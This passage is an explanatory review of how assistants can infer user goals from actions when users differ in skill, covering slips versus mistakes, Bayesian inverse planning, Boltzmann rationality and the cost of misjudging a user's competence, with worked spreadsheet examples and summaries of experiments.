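# Inferring What a User Is Trying to Do When Users Differ Widely in Competence

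## Goals, errors and competence: what has to be told apart

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do or say. Software assistants now have to do this for users who range from complete beginners to specialists. Psychologists, roboticists and builders of tutoring software have all worked on the problem, and all have had to deal with the fact that people make errors, so their actions are an imperfect guide to their goals.

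A spreadsheet user selects a column and presses Delete, which erases the figures. The user may have wanted them gone for good because the column was left over from an old draft, or may have wanted only to hide them for a printout and not known about the command for hiding a column. The keypress and the resulting screen are the same in both cases, but an assistant should stay quiet in the first and offer to restore the figures in the second.

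Users know their own goals, but an assistant has to infer them from the users' behaviour. Users, in turn, have to infer from a tool how it works, which its designer already knows. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) treats both inferences as versions of one kind of reasoning. Beginners often get wrong how a tool works, which is a large part of why their goals are hard to infer.

### Goals, plans and the ways they fail

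A goal, or intent, is the outcome a person wants. A plan is the way the person means to get there, and an action is one step the person takes. A slip is an error in which the person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) gives the example of someone driving home from the university who means to stop at the fish store. The goal is to get fish. The plan is to take the usual road home and turn off at the right place, and each turn of the wheel is an action. But the road home is the stronger habit, so the driver misses the turn and arrives home without any fish.

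Small changes to the story produce different kinds of error. If the driver buys the fish at noon and leaves it in a hot car until six, as he planned, dinner is ruined. This is a mistake, a wrong plan carried out as intended. If the store closed down last week and the driver hasn't heard, the problem is a false belief. His plan and his driving would both have been fine if the store were still open.

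Psychologists have a standard test for sorting such cases. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, asks first whether the person intended to act, then whether the actions went as planned, and then whether they achieved the desired outcome. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake. The test works well for an investigator who can interview the physician afterwards. It is harder for an assistant to use because every question depends on knowing the person's intention, which the assistant is still trying to infer.

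False belief doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Norman's best computer example is the "mode error", in which someone types text into an editor that is waiting for commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of recovering it. The user had a sound intention and typed correctly, but was wrong about which mode the editor was in. In *Errors in Human Performance*, Norman (1980) classed misread situations as mistakes, but in 1981 he classed mode errors as slips. It seems cleaner to treat false belief as a separate category, if only because the remedy is different. Someone with a false belief needs a fact and may need no other help.

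The keypress in the spreadsheet has at least four possible explanations. The user may have wanted the column gone, hit Delete instead of the key beside it (a slip), thought Delete would hide the column (a mistake), or thought the file was a spare copy (a false belief).

Small actions also serve activities, which in turn serve longer-term aims. *"What Are You Really Trying to Do?"* (2026), a paper on everyday computer use, gives the example of someone planning a relocation, whose activity looks like unrelated fragments spread over several apps. An action can serve one goal and defeat another. Pressing Delete may achieve the goal of removing a column but prevent the user from sending a correct budget on Friday, if a total elsewhere in the file draws on those figures. An execution error is an action or request that does not serve the person's own goal, so identifying an error requires first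 specifying which goal is meant.

### Three kinds of skill

Competence is how reliably a person's actions or requests serve that person's own goal in a given task. Because it is a rate, one error is little evidence of it. Norman suspected that slips become more likely with skill, and Reason gives a mechanism that would explain this. Practised sequences run automatically, which makes them fast but also lets them go in the wrong direction. Reason writes that "the best people can make the worst errors". An odd keypress is therefore weak evidence that the user is a beginner.

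The word "skill" also covers three abilities, and a person can easily have one without the others: domain expertise (knowledge of the subject), skill with the tool, and skill at describing what one wants. An accountant with thirty years' practice who switched to a new spreadsheet program last week knows exactly which figures belong in the report, but she presses the wrong key. Her trainee knows every shortcut but has no idea why the depreciation column matters, so he uses the program correctly to delete a column the report needs. A third colleague knows both the accounts and the program, but he asks an assistant to "clean this up" and gets something he never wanted because he didn't describe what he had in mind.

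The ability to write prompts, the written instructions a user gives a language model, gets less attention than it deserves. According to the survey *How to Ask the AI* (2026), even experienced users find it hard to organise an effective prompt, and a slight rephrasing can change the model's response. An expert's request can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the expert's subject.

Researchers do not always separate knowledge of a subject from skill with its tools or command of its vocabulary. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026), a study of estimating expertise from workplace messages, counts experience with specific tools as one facet of domain knowledge. *ExPerT* (2026), a system that adapts answers to a user's knowledge of the topic, uses a five-step scale from "novice" to "expert" and defines the expert partly by the ability to use specialised terms. Experts do tend to use such terms,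 but this definition treats vocabulary as part of knowledge, and *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) points out that anyone can copy a query full of jargon from the web. It must also be common for experts to avoid jargon, as when an accountant writes "the column with the yearly write-downs" because she expects a machine to need plain words.

Which of the three kinds of competence matters most depends on the evidence the assistant has. A keypress mainly reflects skill with the tool, and a typed request mainly reflects skill at describing what one wants. Judging whether the column should be removed at all requires domain expertise.

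### Inverse planning

Errors can carry information about goals. In an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, retold in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an 18-month-old watches a man with an armful of books walk up to a closed cabinet, bang the books against the door several times and make a puzzled noise. The child then opens the cabinet, having understood what the man was trying to do without seeing him succeed.

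Inverse planning is a formal account of how such an inference could work. Planning runs from a goal to actions. An observer who has a model of how people plan can run it backwards and ask which goal would best explain the actions. The tool for this is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal)

P(goal), the prior, is the probability of the goal before the person acted. P(action | goal), the likelihood, is the probability that a person with that goal would take the action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to one. In the spreadsheet, the prior is how often users at this point want a column removed and how often they want it hidden. The likelihood for "hidden" is how often someone who wants a column hidden would press Delete. For several actions in a row, one multiplies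 the likelihoods of the steps.

The prior can come from records of what users generally want. The likelihood needs a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value of an action, for a given goal, is how well things can be expected to go for someone who takes it. Better actions are exponentially more probable, but worse ones still happen. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly value affects choice. With β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the person wants, so behaviour carries no information about the goal and the observer is left with the prior. With very large β, the person practically always takes the best action, so a single inferior step is enough to rule a goal out. Between these extremes, a person choosing between two actions whose values differ by one unit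 picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 99% at β = 5.

The formula covers requests as well as keypresses. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" as a choice among all the things the speaker could have said, and score each one by the behaviour it describes. β then measures how well people pick their words, and it need not match the β of the same person's keypresses. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, similarly note that showing a robot what to do can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so they fit β separately for each kind of feedback.

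Jeon and colleagues derive this formula as the distribution that assumes the least about someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option. A wider margin gives a lower β, which fairly represents lower competence. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) calls the formula the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward) and derives it from axioms, but he states that these axioms prescribe how an artificial agent should choose. Neither derivation shows that human errors actually follow the curve. There are some grounds for doubt, because Reason stresses that errors take recurrent, predictable forms, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that a single β treats them as uniform noise.

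The idea comes mainly from inverse reinforcement learning and cognitive science. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function (a score for how desirable each outcome is) from observed, optimal behaviour. Even assuming a demonstrator who made no errors, they found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In cognitive science, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, used Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula to model how ordinary people infer each other's goals. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have finished an errand or changed her mind, or she may be acting for no good reason.

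They tested these explanations on 16 people at MIT, who watched cartoon aliens move around obstacles toward one of three marked goals and rated which goal each alien was pursuing. A model that gave the alien one fixed goal, and so had to treat every detour as noise, correlated with the ratings at 0.83 at best. A model that let the alien change its goal reached 0.98. A second group saw whole paths and then judged what the alien had wanted at some earlier point. The gap was wider for these judgments, with correlations of roughly 0.6 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. People therefore preferred to explain a detour by a new goal rather than by poor navigation. The instructions may have encouraged this a little, since they described the aliens as intelligent.

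### The likelihood depends on competence

A detour can be evidence about the user's goal or evidence of error. Bayes' rule can't settle which until the likelihood is specified, and the likelihood depends on the user's competence. A practised user who wants a column hidden will almost never press Delete, so that keypress is strong evidence that they want the column removed. A newcomer who doesn't know that columns can be hidden might press Delete with either goal, so the same keypress is very weak evidence of which one they have. The assistant observes only the keypress, not the user's goal or competence.

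In the formula, β and the value of the action appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other has no observable effect. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which studies players in competitive games, notes that a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake. This form of the problem is fairly mild, because the observer still learns which outcome the person prefers, though not how much the person cares.

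Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, including any biases. They show that any behaviour can result from any reward function, given some planner. The user who pressed Delete may be a competent person who wanted the column gone, or someone who badly wanted to keep it and reliably does the opposite of what would help. Further observation cannot separate these explanations, because they predict the same actions everywhere. Preferring the simpler one does not help either, because both are about equally simple to describe. In probabilistic terms, the likelihood of the behaviour given the goal is undefined without a prior over planners.

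The theorem establishes that the assumption about competence has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour under study. It concerns an observer who assumes nothing about people, but a real assistant need not start from there and can assume, for example, that people rarely delete columns because they want to keep them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that the model of error is "the main affair". He grants that simple error models have so far been good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will be adequate for running a company.

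Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier researchers often made the assumption by default, either by leaving β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or by fixing it at a rule-of-thumb value for everyone.

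## What happens when the model assumes a skilled user

The goal an assistant infers can depend on the β it assumes. Suppose a spreadsheet user has just pressed Delete, and past records show that nine users in ten at this point want the column hidden and one in ten wants it deleted. Suppose also that the user could only press Delete or choose Hide, and that an action is worth 1 if it fits the user's goal and 0 if it doesn't.

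An assistant that assumes a skilled user might set β to 4. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of the keypress under each goal:

P(Delete | wants it deleted) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 55.6 = 0.982

P(Delete | wants it hidden) = e⁰ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 1 / 55.6 = 0.018

Multiplying by the priors gives 0.1 × 0.982 = 0.098 for "deleted" and 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.016 for "hidden". These add up to 0.114, so the assistant's belief that the user wants the column deleted is 0.098 / 0.114 = 0.86.

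With β = 1 the steps are the same:

P(Delete | wants it deleted) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731

P(Delete | wants it hidden) = e⁰ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 1 / 3.72 = 0.269

The products are now 0.1 × 0.731 = 0.073 and 0.9 × 0.269 = 0.242, which add up to 0.315. The belief in "deleted" is 0.073 / 0.315 = 0.23.

So one assistant stays quiet and the other offers to restore the figures, although both saw the same keypress and had the same records. In this example, the keypress multiplies the odds on "deleted" by e^β. Those odds start at one to nine, so the assistant favours "deleted" after the keypress only if β is above about 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine.

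### Measuring the cost of a wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much a wrong β harms the robot's inferences, mostly with simulated people. They used a gridworld, a ten-by-ten board of tiles in four colours with a finishing square in one corner. Each colour had a reward that only the person knew, and the robot had to infer the four rewards from the person's behaviour. The researchers scaled every set of rewards to the same overall size and limited the possible sets to 1,000 so that they could apply Bayes' rule exactly.

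The robot could learn from three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers across the board. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two routes. In an emergency stop, the person chooses where the robot should halt on its planned route. The Boltzmann formula applies to all three, with the options being the next moves, the two routes and the possible stopping points, respectively.

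They estimated each person's β with calibration tasks, in which the robot already knows the reward. β is then the only unknown, so the robot can pick the value that makes the person's responses most probable. They used four known rewards with five responses to each, then had the robot infer an unknown reward from five new responses. The twenty calibration responses were enough to recover a simulated person's β to within about 0.05 on average.

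The paper compared a robot that used the fitted β with one that always assumed β = 1 and one that had the true value. It measured each robot's regret, the share of the achievable gain over random behaviour that the robot loses by acting on the rewards it inferred. When people were much noisier than β = 1, the robot that assumed β = 1 did far worse than the other two, which performed almost identically. When people were more reliable than β = 1, that robot underestimated them but lost very little. The paper therefore advises erring towards a low β when no good estimate is available.

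Three propositions back up this advice, though one is too strong as a general claim. It states that if the person always chooses the best option, the true goal is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes, meaning that no other goal makes the observed choice more probable. The proof relies on the chosen option scoring highest under the true goal, which is still the case after every score is multiplied by β. The proposition holds for the spreadsheet, where someone who wants a column deleted is more likely to press Delete than someone who doesn't, at any β above zero. It can fail elsewhere because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also varies with the goal. For example, if a user wants the column deleted but would be almost as happy to have it hidden, pressing Delete is the best choice, but the formula makes it more probable under a strong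 wish to delete than under the user's actual mild wish.

Another proposition is that the robot grows more confident as its assumed β rises. The proof starts from a uniform prior (all goals equally probable) and compares the two extremes of β. At β = 0 the robot's belief stays uniform, and as β grows without limit its belief concentrates on the goals for which the observed choice was best. This result also depends on the uniform prior. The spreadsheet assistant starts 90% sure of "hidden", so raising β first makes it less sure, until it is evenly split at β = 2.2, and then increasingly sure of "deleted".

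The remaining proposition is that the probability of a bad choice under the person's true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The bad choice is exp(−β × the difference in value) times as likely as a better option the person could have taken. Since the better option's probability is at most 1, the bad choice's probability can't exceed that factor. For a user who wants the column hidden, the model gives pressing Delete a probability of 0.27 at β = 1, 0.018 at β = 4 and 0.0003 at β = 8. This argument doesn't depend on the prior, and it seems to me the strongest part of the case against overestimation.

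### The price of assuming less skill

Maximum likelihood ignores the prior, so the reassurance about skilled people holds only when the prior is uniform, as Ghosal and colleagues note. If users wanted columns hidden and deleted equally often, one press of Delete would raise the assistant's probability that the user wants the column deleted to 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 4. Underestimating an expert would then make the assistant less confident, but its best guess would still be correct. With the lopsided prior, an assistant that assumes β = 1 gives deletion a probability of only 0.23, so its best guess is wrong when an expert wants the column deleted.

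How much this matters depends on how skilled the user is. The table shows how many users press Delete among 1,000 practised users whose true β is 4 and 1,000 newcomers whose true β is 1, with the same mix of goals in both groups.

| | Pressed Delete and wanted it deleted | Pressed Delete but wanted it hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Practised users (β = 4) | 98 | 16 |
| Newcomers (β = 1) | 73 | 242 |

An assistant that assumes β = 4 for everyone accepts every press and misreads 242 newcomers. One that assumes β = 1 for everyone doubts every press and misreads 98 practised users. With the correct β, the assistant still misreads 73 newcomers and 16 practised users, so the wrong β adds 169 errors among newcomers and 82 among practised users. Overestimating skill is worse, both because it adds more errors and because losing figures is worse than dismissing an unneeded offer of help, but underestimating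 it still adds errors for skilled users who knew what they were doing.

More precisely, they fall on skilled users who want something unusual. An expert who wants the column hidden uses the Hide command, which matches the prior, and has no trouble at any β. An expert who wants it deleted can eventually raise the assistant's belief in that goal above one half by deleting more columns for the same reason, but at β = 1 this takes three presses. If experts delete columns more often than other people do, a prior based on everyone's records makes things worse for them.

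Ghosal and colleagues' appendix contains slight evidence of this drawback. There they score the robots by how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones, and the underestimating robot did worse on that measure, even though it still chose good routes.

A more recent test partly supports their advice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated demonstrators at four levels of skill, from random to optimal, and had its method assume each level in turn. With very few demonstrations, the method did best when it underestimated the demonstrator's skill. With more data, assuming the correct β mattered more, and a slight underestimate was still better than an overestimate. However, the demonstrators' rewards in the paper's gridworlds came from the same bell curve that the method used as its prior, and the scores are averages, so they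 reveal little about how well the method works for a person whose goal is rare.

With unlimited data, a wrong β may do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an observer who knows exactly how often a person takes each action in every situation. Such an observer can assume any positive β and still rank all courses of action correctly, because halving β only doubles the inferred values. This works only if the values can be rescaled. The spreadsheet example prevents that by fixing them at 1 and 0, and Ghosal and colleagues prevent it by fixing the overall size of the rewards. An assistant that has seen only one keypress also lacks the observer's complete knowledge of how often the user takes each action.

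### Errors that follow a pattern

A low β protects an assistant from random errors. It helps much less with a newcomer who thinks Delete hides columns, because this person will press Delete every time. At β = 1, the assistant's probability that the user wants the columns deleted reaches 0.69 after three presses and 0.94 after five, so the low β only delays the wrong conclusion by a few columns.

Ghosal and colleagues tested three systematic biases. Myopic demonstrators gave too little weight to later rewards, "extremal" demonstrators cared about the best moment of a route more than its total, and optimists overrated the chance of good outcomes (pessimists underrated it). Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and the extremal bias. For demonstrators with both, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting β did not reduce regret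 for optimism. One reason is that the best-fitting β for an optimist varied considerably between rewards, so a value measured on calibration tasks didn't carry over to the task that mattered. At some extreme settings, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally badly, so no β could have distinguished the true one.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, examined more kinds of bias and were more critical of the Boltzmann model. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for calculating an action's value from its immediate reward and what can follow, and altered one part at a time. Changing the probabilities of outcomes produces an optimist or someone with an illusion of control, while shortening the planning horizon produces a myopic person. They used only simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's true reward to check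 the inference.

When the observer assumed a Boltzmann-rational person but the person had a systematic bias, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Assuming the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than the biases did when the observer modelled them correctly. In one gridworld, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond that range. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one.

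This seems to conflict with the finding that a fitted β helps with myopia. Part of the explanation may be that Chan and colleagues kept β at 10 in their random test problems instead of refitting it to each biased person, so some of the damage came from ordinary overestimation of the person's skill. They also found that even a rough model of the error often helps a lot. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or the wrong variety of myopia, usually did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

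Their other result is that a person's errors can make their preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, the driver wanted to merge into the right-hand lane while holding a target speed, and the observer had to infer how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preference, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged when speed mattered little to them, but they left the road to overtake when it mattered a lot, which revealed their preference. On random test problems, every type of bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the observer learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, given enough data. But the observer has to know the bias precisely to benefit, and an assistant that has just met a user does not know it.

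Skalse and Abate's theorems explain why patterned errors cause so much more trouble than a wrong β. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how steeply the person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions lead to, the inferred goal can be nearly unrelated to the true one, even with unlimited data. The newcomer who thinks Delete hides columns is an example of the second error, since the assistant assumes that users know what the key does. An observer who assumes that people never err is in the worst position. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that this optimality model is "not robust to any misspecification", whereas the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds.

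Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too show that tiny errors in the model of the person can ruin the inference, but they construct those errors to affect exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. They then assume log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action attractive again. Under that assumption, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so every improvement to the model lowers the maximum expected error.

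The researchers tested this on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. Ten people played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers changed the assumed player from a near-perfect one to one more like the real players. The test was easy because only the position of the pad had to be inferred. The researchers also pooled the ten players into a single imitation of human play, which averages out their differences in skill. An assistant choosing between "hide" and "delete" is probably closer to this situation than to the worst cases in Skalse and Abate, but an assistant that has to work out what somebody wants from a whole report is not.

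Calibration tasks can also help with patterned errors if they measure more than β. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on behaviour from tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards from behaviour without a pre-chosen formula for how people err. The training data must include examples of the relevant errors, so a system trained on practised users would presumably still misread newcomers.

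### Easier questions for people who make many errors

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven real people, aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five sets of tile rewards and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each set. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, because the game moved six steps a second and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the player didn't press a key in time. For the comparisons, people could take as long as they liked and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour.

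For each person, the researchers fitted β on four sets of rewards and tested the robot on the fifth. The fitted β beat the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), but the two did not differ clearly for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly (p = 0.34). The gain was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these results deserve some caution.

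The players knew the rewards because the screen displayed them. Their demonstrations were poor because they had trouble with the controls, so a robot that had applied the same low β to their comparisons would have given too little weight to good answers. Likewise, the spreadsheet user's clumsy keypresses are no reason to doubt a clear reply to a question.

For very noisy people, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even when β is the same for both. At high β, demonstrations are more informative because the person picks from every possible route. At low β, the person picks almost at random from those routes, most of which reveal little about the goal. A comparison offers only two options, which the robot can choose so that the answer helps identify the goal. A spreadsheet assistant could similarly ask "hide or delete?", although whether it should interrupt at all is a separate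 decision.

### Assumed skill in language models

An assistant can overestimate people even if it has no explicit β. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large set of human decisions and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. People make the same assumption when they interpret one another, which fits the way Baker and colleagues' participants explained detours by a change of goal. Newer models may predict people more accurately, but a model that learns from human interpretations of behaviour could easily learn the same assumption.

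Training can build in a similar assumption. Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the standard preference model treats all annotators alike. A common remedy gives each annotator a separate β but keeps it the same in every context, so an annotator who is reliable about grammar but unreliable about statistics gets the same β for both.

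*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* instead sets β separately for each judgement. A language model estimates the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and β falls from near 1 towards 0 as that probability rises past a threshold. In tests with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, models trained with the adjusted β still chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. The estimate depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so when someone with statistical training avoids a well-known fallacy, their judgement keeps full weight. This avoids much of the discounting that a low β for every judgement would apply to skilled people.

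It works because a fallacy is an error whatever the annotator wants. But pressing Delete is an error only if the user wanted to hide the column, so an assistant has to guess the user's goal before it can discount the keypress.

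## Choosing a model of how people go wrong

Random noise is a poor model of a novice's mistakes because novices often repeat the same one, like the newcomer who always presses Delete to hide columns. Researchers have proposed several other models, each suited to a different kind of error.

### Errors that repeat

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A on each of the last four days. Most people would predict route A for the fifth day. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B because, once the goal and the current situation are known, earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

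Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to whole policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation, such as "always take route A". Better policies are exponentially more probable before the observer has seen anything, and Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards policies that match what the person does. After four days on route A, most of the probability is on policies that choose route A.

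This changes how an assistant should count evidence. In the spreadsheet example, the noise model at β = 1 reached a belief of 0.94 in "deleted" after five presses because it counted each press separately. Suppose instead that a newcomer chooses between Delete and Hide once, with the odds that β = 1 gives for a single press, and then repeats that choice. The first press raises the belief from 0.10 to 0.23. The next four add nothing, because the newcomer would repeat the first choice whatever the goal. This protects the newcomer, but a practised user who wants to delete five columns can no longer make that clear by deleting them. The assistant would need other evidence, such as whether the user sees the result and presses Undo.

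Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than chance. The policy model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other players, although it started with no human data and had less than three minutes per game to learn a player's habits.

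But the researchers already knew what the players wanted. They expected better predictions to lead to better goal inference but left that to future work. Their formula still treats good policies as the most likely, so it probably suits a competent person with odd habits better than a complete beginner.

### False beliefs about the controls

A model of habits can predict that a newcomer will press Delete again, but it doesn't explain why. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about how the controls work. It keeps the Boltzmann formula but calculates the value of each action from what the person expects it to do. At β = 4, a user who wants a column hidden presses Delete 2% of the time if they know what both commands do, and 98% of the time if they think only Delete will hide it. In this model, competence depends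 on the user's beliefs as well as on β.

The user first performs tasks with known goals, and the algorithm searches for the beliefs about the controls that would make the user's actions most probable. It then keeps those beliefs fixed when inferring unknown goals. A single known task is not enough, because a user who thinks every button leads straight to the target could behave in any way. Tasks with different targets rule out this explanation, since the same button can't lead straight to all of them.

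Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid. They scrambled the buttons so that, for example, "left" moved the user down. The algorithm inferred the users' beliefs more accurately when it had data from more targets, and when the scrambling was the same everywhere instead of varying from place to place. In a separate test, the two-step method recovered what the users wanted, but a standard method that assumed the users' beliefs were correct did not. A method that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time beat chance but did much worse than the two-step method, as one might expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

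They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the game in which Hong and colleagues' players later misjudged gravity. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, with nine possible landing sites. The algorithm searched for the game physics that would make the unassisted play closest to optimal, and the result was a slower game than the real one. The program then assisted players by calculating where each keypress would have taken the craft in the slower game and choosing the real action that would bring it closest to that point. With assistance, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

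The study shows that the assistance worked, but it is weaker evidence about what the players believed. Someone with slow reactions who understood the physics perfectly would also play as if the game were slower. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which probably makes landing easier whatever the player believes. The study also doesn't show that the method can tell people apart. The program helped each player using a model fitted to the pooled games of earlier players, and a model fitted afterwards to that player alone matched the pooled one.

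The method also assumes that a user's beliefs don't change. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a system but still find it hard to control. It is less reasonable for a newcomer, who may learn what Delete does the first time they use it.

Later work has extended the idea to instructions. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) looks for subgoals that users leave out because they understand the task differently from the assistant. For example, someone who asks an assistant to email a report may not mention saving it first because they think the program saves automatically.

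Average accuracy may not show whether modelling beliefs helps. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a learned model with separate components for what an agent wants and what it believes. Removing the belief component hardly changed how well the model predicted goals. But the agents wrongly believed at most five of 24 places to be closed, so their beliefs seldom affected where they went. Average accuracy in such cases is a poor guide to how much modelling beliefs would help with a newcomer whose one false belief determines every keypress.

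### Planning only a few steps ahead

People with correct beliefs can still fail to think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person as a planner who thinks a little, acts and then thinks again.

The simulated planner first draws a search budget, the number of situations it will examine before acting. With the researchers' usual settings, this budget averages 38 situations. The planner then explores possible moves, usually following those that seem to lead efficiently towards the goal but sometimes following a worse one. The Boltzmann formula governs this exploration, so the randomness is in the planning and not in the actions. When the budget runs out, the planner carries out whatever partial plan it has. It plans again only when it reaches the end of that plan or meets a situation the plan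 did not cover.

Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, uses many of these planners as hypotheses about the person. It starts with several planners for each possible goal and then repeats four steps as the person acts:

1. It extends the plan of any planner that has run out of moves and leaves the other plans alone.
2. It compares each planner's position with the person's and gives more weight to the planners that match.
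3. If a few planners hold most of the weight, it discards the poor ones and copies the good ones. It can also revive a discarded goal or revise a plan from the point where it stopped matching the person.
4. It adds up the weights for each goal, which gives the current probability of that goal.

The algorithm doesn't need a complete plan for every goal in advance. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, told MIT CSAIL that "you don't need to think further ahead than they do". Planning less saves time, which matters for an assistant that has to keep up with its user. In a maze test, the algorithm averaged 0.86 seconds per step, whereas a standard Boltzmann method took 154 seconds.

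The maze contains three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In one example, a person wants the blue gem, which requires two keys, but picks up only one and sets off. The red gem requires no key, so picking up a key is evidence against red, and the algorithm favours the yellow gem. Then the person turns back and fetches the second key. A planner who wanted the yellow gem would have no reason to fetch it, but one who wanted the blue gem and had not looked far enough ahead would now need it, so the algorithm switches to blue.

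The Boltzmann method still gives yellow a high probability after the person turns back. It treats the noise in each step as independent, so undoing earlier steps is fairly likely whatever the goal. Under the planning model, a person is unlikely to turn back without a reason.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared both methods with the judgements that eight people made every six steps while watching ten routes. Six of the routes were inefficient or failed. The planning model correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89 and the Boltzmann method at 0.51, even though the researchers had given the Boltzmann method advance access to the routes. For the route with the second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. This was a small pilot study, and it measured agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about a goal.

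A separate test used routes from five real people, each of whom provided 30 in the maze and 30 in a block-stacking task. Three quarters of the way through a route, the algorithm ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the block-stacking task. These are good results for a model that the researchers had not fitted to those people.

The algorithm was built to accommodate poor planning, but it was still most accurate with good planners. In the maze, its accuracy was 73% when the simulated planners had the budget it assumed, and fell to 53% when they gave up early, after examining only about eight situations on average. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the drop is partly because highly random actions reveal little about anyone's goal. Accuracy rose to 90% when the planners had a better sense of distance than the algorithm assumed.

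The original algorithm also needs a fixed list of possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes this limit by writing candidate goals as short computer programs, and it allows for imperfect choices in planning and physical movement. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, also model imprecise movement, using simulated bodies instead of the dot-like figures of earlier experiments, but they do not study mistakes.

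### Errors in the goal, the plan and the action

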